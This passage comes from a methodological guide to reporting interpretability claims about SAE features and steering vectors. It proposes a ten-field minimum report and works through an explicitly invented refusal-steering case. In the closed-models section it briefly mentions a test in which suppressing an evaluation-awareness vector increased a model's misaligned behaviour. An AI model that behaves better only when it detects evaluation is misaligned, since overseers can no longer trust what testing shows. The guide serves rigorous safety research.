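The argument for waiting is much weaker against rules that only require disclosure. If researchers report that they used a cosine cut-off of 0.7 and publish the values for each feature, later readers can apply a better cut-off to the same data. Waiting makes this harder, because nobody can recover a threshold or a software version that was never written down. The related worry that standards stifle new ideas also applies mainly to rules about method, since a researcher who invents a new kind of intervention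 can still report how strong it was. Lan and colleagues answer this worry by proposing minimal guidelines and removing any that turn out to be arbitrary.

### Checklists as ritual

Authors may learn to fill in a form without changing their work. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and suggest giving reviewers guidance on telling real assumptions from boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation.

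The ARRIVE trial suggests that the worry is justified, and reviewer guidance alone may not be enough. Boilerplate is easiest to write where a form allows general statements. "We assume that our features are monosemantic" could appear unchanged in a hundred papers, whereas "Three of 100 matched controls exceeded the tested feature" has to agree with the published data. Numbers can also be wrong or selective, but other people can find the error.

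Sustained criticism may also change reporting habits without a reporting form. Lin and Liu's coders read 30 abstracts and found that all six papers on SAEs used a validation metric in place of assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the literature on how patching can mislead. The samples are tiny, and other differences between the two groups could explain the result, but it is consistent with Lan and colleagues' argument for continuous review.

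### Who pays

One objection to reporting standards is that small groups have less money for computing and fewer people to prepare data for release. This objection is more serious when a standard requires new experiments than when it requires only disclosure. Researchers who kept records can report the layer, coefficient, SAE file and number of controls with almost no extra work, whereas Mahale's sweep took 1,320 circuit discovery runs. Mahale says the stability measurement takes little computation relative to the sweep, which is true, but a team that had planned a single analysis would have to run the sweep first.

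The upper levels of Mechanistic Validity are demanding as well, since they require several independent methods and, for "validated", an account of every component. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* reduces this burden by treating the middle and lower levels as publishable results in their own right. If reviewers came to expect "triangulated" routinely, large laboratories would have a clear advantage. Lan and colleagues suggest a fairer rule, under which a study that can't meet a guideline for technical reasons reports an estimate of how much uncertainty the omission adds.

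Language models could do some of the checking cheaply. Joshi and colleagues estimate that using eight models to classify the wording of their 186 claims cost about $139, or roughly nine cents per classification. The models' classifications agreed only moderately, so a conference could use them to flag sentences for a human reviewer but not to reject papers.

Reporting standards also take up time, both for authors and for the people who check their work. Lan and colleagues note that researchers gain little prestige from verifying small parts of other people's papers. They hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers, but this is untested.

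### Closed models

A company can't publish a commercial model's weights just so that others can repeat a steering experiment. It may also withhold other details, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet. None of the proposals in the table includes guidance for such cases.

However, much of what a reader needs does not depend on the weights. In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour. To interpret the increase, a reader needs to know how many prompts it is based on, how long the subtracted vector was relative to a typical activation, how many random vectors of the same length the researchers tried, and what rates of misaligned behaviour those vectors produced. Anthropic could report all of these as counts or ratios without revealing the model's size or training.

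Readers would still have to trust the developer's numbers. An outside auditor with confidential access could rerun the experiment and publish the outcome, and a hash of the plan, deposited beforehand, would show that nobody had changed it. If even that is impossible, the report can at least list each withheld item and the reason for withholding it, so that readers don't think it was left out by accident.

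### Engineering without causal theory

Someone who steers a model to make it more useful may not care whether the feature is a real unit of the model's computation. Lin and Liu accept this, and their protocol covers only papers that use causal language. Other authors can avoid it by describing their results in different terms. This exemption works for a study that only records when features fire, but not for one that steers the model, because "adding this vector raised refusals" is a causal claim even if the paper never uses the word "causal".

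Lan and colleagues answer that "it works" also needs a definition. A model that steers well on one benchmark may fail on the cases that matter after deployment, and users can find this out only if the developers recorded which tests they ran.

The objection justifies a shorter report. An engineer who claims only that a vector changes refusals need not defend the SAE as the model's true dictionary or show that no other mechanism exists. They must still report how strongly the vector was applied, the controls, the side effects and the exact vector, because each affects whether the tool will work for others. Claims may also be easier to word accurately in plain engineering language. In Joshi and colleagues' pilot, an average of 35% of claims per paper went beyond their evidence in seven applied papers, compared with 64% in 16 papers on circuit discovery.

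## A minimum report, item by item

The ten fields in the form below can hold everything a reader needs to judge a claim about a feature. The form is this reference's own synthesis of the proposals and experiments described so far. No journal, conference or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has checked whether two people would fill it in the same way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, did check their standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities by having five people use a draft to score two published reports. They then reworded the criteria in response to the scorers' comments.

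Their rule that all the required information must be in one document also applies here unchanged. A link to a code repository therefore can't replace stating the number of controls in the report.

| Field | What the authors state | Required for | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The behaviour, the scoring rule and the prompts | Every claim | Readers mistake a result about one scoring rule for a result about the behaviour |
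| Model and dictionary | Exact revisions, layer and hook point, and the feature's number or vector | Every claim | Another team tests a different feature with the same number |
| Choice of feature | Number of candidates, the score that ranked them, and the prompts behind it | Every claim | The best of thousands passes for a feature picked in advance |
| Intervention | Formula, strength relative to activation length, and tokens edited | Control claims only | An extreme push passes for a mild one |
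| Comparisons | Type and number of controls, what they match, and all their results | Every claim | An arbitrary direction or an untrained model would have done as well |
| Thresholds | Each cut-off, the date of the decision, and results at neighbouring values | Every claim | The authors moved a cut-off after a near miss |
| Results with uncertainty | Counts for every condition, and intervals based on the number of prompts | Every claim | Many samples from a few prompts pass for broad evidence |
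| Off-target effects | Changes in other abilities and in text quality at the same strength | Control claims only | General damage passes for a specific effect |
| Protocol version and changes | Dated plan, code commit, and every later change with its reason | Every claim | A second attempt passes for the first |
| Refutation | A result that would have made the authors withdraw the claim | Every claim | No possible result could have counted against the claim |

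"Every claim" includes a claim that a label fits a feature. Authors may enter "not run" or "withheld" but should leave no field empty.

### Entries that are easy to get wrong

The scoring rule can decide the result even when the controls are sound. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length, using several ways of encoding the model's answers. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and 0.00 with the encoding reversed. Replacing one random vector with another changed either average by less than 0.4, so adding more random vectors would not have revealed the problem. The steering vectors may push partly towards a meaning and partly towards a particular answer symbol, so that the two effects cancel when the symbols are swapped. Reports of multiple-choice tests should therefore include results from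 at least two encodings.

The choice of feature also depends on the prompts used to find it. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. When they pooled the groups within a task, differences between groups accounted for most of a typical coefficient. In a search for a refusal feature, if the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones, the top candidate could be a feature for length. Authors can guard against this by reporting how the two sets of prompts differ.

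For the off-target field, the data used to choose the coefficient matter. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with difference-of-means vectors and chose the settings in a fixed order. Raj first used behavioural data to choose the layer, then chose a coefficient that kept accuracy losses on three benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the pessimistic end of a 95% interval. Raj then froze both settings, tested them on new data, and did not change them after a failure.

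On the new data, only 37.5% of the frozen settings passed both the behavioural and the accuracy tests with the 1-point budget, compared with 72.7% with the 3-point budget. Some of the failures at 1 point are probably noise, because if steering changes whether the model is right on 3% of 1,500 questions, the interval around the change in accuracy extends about 0.9 points to either side. Even so, accuracy on the data used to choose a coefficient poorly predicts its side effects. Raj also found that settings within budget could harm abilities outside the three benchmarks, so the off-target field should separate the tasks that influenced the choice from those that did not.

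A single random direction is a risky baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, an open language model, both ways along a direction found with a probe, and also along one random direction. At one steering strength, the random direction alone lowered the measured outcome by 6.58 points.

| Steering along the probe's direction | Change relative to the random direction | Change relative to no steering |
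|---|---|---|
| Positive | +23.70 | +17.12 |
| Negative | −17.78 | −24.36 |

The last column adds −6.58 to the one before it. Positive steering looks stronger when compared with the random direction, while negative steering looks stronger when compared with no steering. Authors should give the raw rates for all conditions so that readers can calculate both comparisons.

The version fields take little work if researchers keep records as they go. Huang lists the software, model revisions, file hashes and checking commands in a single file. The main analysis reruns in about 200 seconds on an ordinary processor, and repeat runs matched the saved results exactly, except for the timestamp.

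### An invented refusal case

Everything in this example is invented. A team has an SAE for a model called Larch-8B, and feature 7316 is labeled "declining a request".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Steering along feature 7316 makes Larch-8B refuse more often on 200 held-out English requests about medicines and household chemicals. A refusal is a coherent answer that a judge model scores at 0.5 or higher for declining |
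| Model and dictionary | Larch-8B revision 3; TopK SAE release 2 with 16,384 features; output of layer 14; file hashes attached |
| Choice of feature | The only feature with a label about declining; the team picked it before steering anything |
| Intervention | Unit decoder direction added to every generated token with a coefficient of 6; the average activation there has length 40, so the push is 15% |
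| Comparisons | Directions of 50 other features, matched on firing rate and average activation, at the same coefficient: 86 refusals on average, 98 at most. Ablation of matched features: not run. Positive control for ablation: not run |
| Thresholds | Judge's cut-off of 0.5, fixed on 2 March. At 0.4, refusals rise from 91 to 134; at 0.6, from 72 to 115 |
| Results with uncertainty | 80 refusals without steering, 124 with steering, 78 with the feature ablated. Under steering, 50 requests went from answered to refused and 6 from refused to answered. Effect of 22 points, 95% interval 15 to 29 |
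| Off-target effects | Accuracy on 1,000 unrelated questions falls from 71% to 65%. Same test with the matched directions: not run |
| Protocol version and changes | Plan deposited on 2 March; code commit attached. On 5 March, before the held-out run, the team corrected a typing error in the judge's instructions |
| Refutation | The team would have withdrawn the claim if two or more matched directions had reached the feature's count |

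The coherence condition follows *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), which counts an induced refusal as a success only if the text is coherent.

The main results take three short calculations:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{124 - 80}{200} = 22 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{excess over controls} = \frac{124 - 86}{200} = 19 \text{ points}$$

$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{50 + 1} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 0.02$$

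The matched directions raised refusals by 3 points on average, and the strongest raised them by 9. Since none reached 124, the p-value is the smallest that 50 controls can give. If two had reached it, p would have been 3/51, or about 0.059, which explains the team's refutation rule. A p-value of 0.01 would take at least 99 controls, which at 200 answers each would raise the total from 10,000 to 19,800. Huang could use 1,000 control draws because each recombined effects already measured for individual attention heads, but every steering direction needs its own run.

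To interpret the p-value, readers also need the entry on how the team chose the feature. If the team had tested steering with 300 candidate features and kept the one with the strongest effect, the p-value would be far too small.

The interval requires the number of requests that changed in each direction. If $b$ of $n$ requests change to a refusal and $c$ change to an answer, the standard error is

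$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 50$ and $c = 6$, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from 15 to 29. The same totals of 80 and 124 could also come from $b = 120$ and $c = 76$, in which case the interval would run from about 9 to 35 and steering would have reversed the model's decision on 196 of the 200 requests. It would be misleading to say that such steering simply made the model more cautious, but a report that gave only the totals would look the same in both cases.

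### What the team may write

These data permit the following sentence:

> Steering Larch-8B revision 3 along feature 7316 at 15% of the average activation length raised refusals on 200 held-out requests by 22 points. This was 19 points more than the average increase from steering along 50 matched directions (p = 0.02). Steering along the feature also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by 6 points.

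The sentence should include the loss of accuracy. The loss exceeds even the largest of Raj's three budgets, so Raj's rule would reject this coefficient for practical use. The rise in refusals is still larger than any matched direction produced. But the team didn't test accuracy under the matched directions, so it can't say whether this feature is unusually harmful to accuracy or whether any comparable push would lower it by about 6 points.

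The team cannot claim from these data that "Feature 7316 controls refusal in general," because it tested only one kind of request, in one language, at one strength. It would need results for other requests, languages and strengths, and for steering in the opposite direction, each with its own controls. Different kinds of refusal may also behave differently. Wang, Miehling and colleagues distinguish between refusals that come from safety training and refusals caused by an instruction such as "decline every request." In the two models they studied, a single direction could induce and suppress safety refusals, but even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general contexts. They derived their directions from contrasting examples instead of an SAE, but the warning applies to any refusal direction. With consistent results over a wider range, the team could write that the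 feature controls refusal within that range.

The team also can't write "The model relies on feature 7316 to refuse," because ablating the feature reduced refusals only from 80 to 78. To support that claim, the team would need an ablation that stops many of the ordinary refusals when ablating matched features does not. This result counts somewhat against reliance, but without a positive control nobody knows what the test could have detected. Lin and Liu add that an ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the relevant information over many components. The team could start by checking whether the feature fires on the 80 requests that the model normally refuses. If it never does, the ablation had nothing to remove, and the model can't be relying on the feature's activity there.

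The claim "Feature 7316 is the refusal mechanism" goes furthest beyond the data. Supporting it requires a stated class of alternative mechanisms and evidence against each one. The team's own ablation is evidence against the claim, since the model produced 78 refusals without the feature's contribution. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that directions extracted by different methods could control safety refusals about equally well, which is also hard to reconcile with a unique mechanism. That evidence is weaker if the directions are similar. Two of the methods, averaging the paired differences and taking their main singular vector, can return almost the same direction if the differences share a large average component. The cosines between the directions would show whether this happened.

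### Matching the words to the evidence

Huang ranks causal claims in five steps: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The selected attention heads in GPT-2 reached only the third step, so Huang does not say that they "compute induction". The invented result belongs on the same step because feature 7316 had a larger effect than its matched directions, but the team has not shown that the feature's effect is confined to refusal.

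Small choices of wording can move a sentence up this scale. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers as examples of well-matched language. The verbs in those papers describe what a method achieved, for instance that SAEs "struggle to reach baseline", and leave aside what the model does internally. The same principle applies to the other parts of a sentence:

| Part of the sentence | Wording the invented data permit | Stronger wording | Evidence the stronger wording needs |
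|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Steering along feature 7316" | "Feature 7316" | Ablation with matched controls, to show that the feature has this effect when nobody steers |
| Tense | "raised refusals" | "raises refusals" | Repetition on new sets of prompts |
| Verb | "raised" | "controls" | Specific and consistent effects across a stated range of prompts and strengths |
| Object | "answers that the judge counted as refusals" | "refusal" | Similar results under other scoring rules, including human ratings |
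| Article | "a feature labelled 'declining a request'" | "the refusal feature" | Evidence against other features that could do the same work |
| Scope | "on 200 requests about medicines and chemicals" | No stated scope | Prompts sampled from everything the claim is meant to cover |

A team can justify the stronger wording in one row without justifying it in the others. For example, if it repeated the experiment on five new sets of similar requests and got the same result, it could write "raises" but would still have no grounds for writing "the refusal feature".

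Hedging a claim is less useful than making these changes. Readers can't tell from "Feature 7316 may be the refusal mechanism" which experiment is missing. "Steering along feature 7316 raised refusals on these requests" is a definite statement that another team can test.

### How the sentence shrinks

The permitted sentence depends on several fields at once. The table removes three parts of the report one after another and gives the strongest sentence the report still supports at each stage.

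| Missing from the report | Strongest sentence left |
|---|---|
| Controls | "In Larch-8B revision 3, steering along feature 7316 raised refusals on 200 held-out requests by 22 points" |
| Controls and threshold history | "In an exploratory analysis of Larch-8B revision 3, 124 answers met our definition of a refusal with steering along feature 7316, and 80 without it" |
| Controls, threshold history and versions | "We steered a version of Larch-8B along one direction and counted 124 refusals instead of 80" |

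Without the controls, the team could still conclude that steering caused the rise, because it ran the same requests with and without steering. But it could not calculate the 19-point excess or the p-value, and it could not rule out that any steering vector of the same length would have had the same effect.

Omitting the threshold history weakens the report even if the controls remain, because the p-value of 1/51 assumes that the team planned a single analysis. If the team tried three cut-offs or coefficients and reported the best, a Bonferroni correction turns 1/51 into 3/51, which is above 0.05. The neighbouring results in the form offer some reassurance, since the effect is 21.5 points at cut-offs of both 0.4 and 0.6, but they don't show whether the team also tried other coefficients, judges or sets of requests.

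Without the versions, nobody can repeat the result that the sentence describes. The number 7316 identifies nothing outside one SAE file. Publishing the vector would make the result partly repeatable, but other researchers would still need the right model revision and layer.

### Reporting a closed model

Suppose Larch-8B belongs to a company that will not publish its weights, size or SAE. McCaslin and colleagues' procedure for sensitive details suits this case, although they designed it for chemical and biological tests. The developer leaves the details out of the public report, gives them to an independent party such as a government AI security institute, and confirms exactly which information it has shared. The report includes a statement from that party.

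Applied to the form, the procedure could divide the information like this:

| Fields | Public report | Named auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary | Whether the tested version is the one in public use | Revision, size, layer, SAE file and vector |
| Intervention | Strength relative to activation length, and tokens edited | Raw coefficient and code |
| Comparisons, results and off-target effects | Counts for every condition and every control | Full prompts and outputs |
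| Thresholds, protocol and refutation | Cut-offs, dates, refutation rule and a hash of the plan | The plan and the complete log of changes |

The exact claim and the choice of feature can usually stay public, if necessary without the feature's number.

The auditor's statement should specify what the auditor did, because "independently reviewed" could mean several things. Reading the files can reveal an experiment that the company left out. Recounting the refusals from saved outputs can catch an arithmetic error. To find a fault in the steering code, the auditor would have to inspect it or rerun the experiment with independent code. The auditor could also choose new prompts and draw the matched controls for the rerun, so that the company cannot select favourable ones.

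The public claim should go no further than the public evidence and the auditor's statement together support. If nobody outside the company has checked anything, the strongest justified sentence is "The company reports that steering an undisclosed direction raised refusals on its own test requests from 40% to 62%." If an auditor has rerun the experiment and got similar results, the company can name the auditor and drop "reports", but it should limit the claim to the version the auditor examined.

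McCaslin and colleagues want developers to estimate the difference in capability between the tested and deployed versions when the two differ. A claim about steering needs more than that, because two versions can have equal benchmark scores and still respond differently to the same steering vector. The developer would have to repeat the steering test on the deployed version or state that the claim doesn't cover it.
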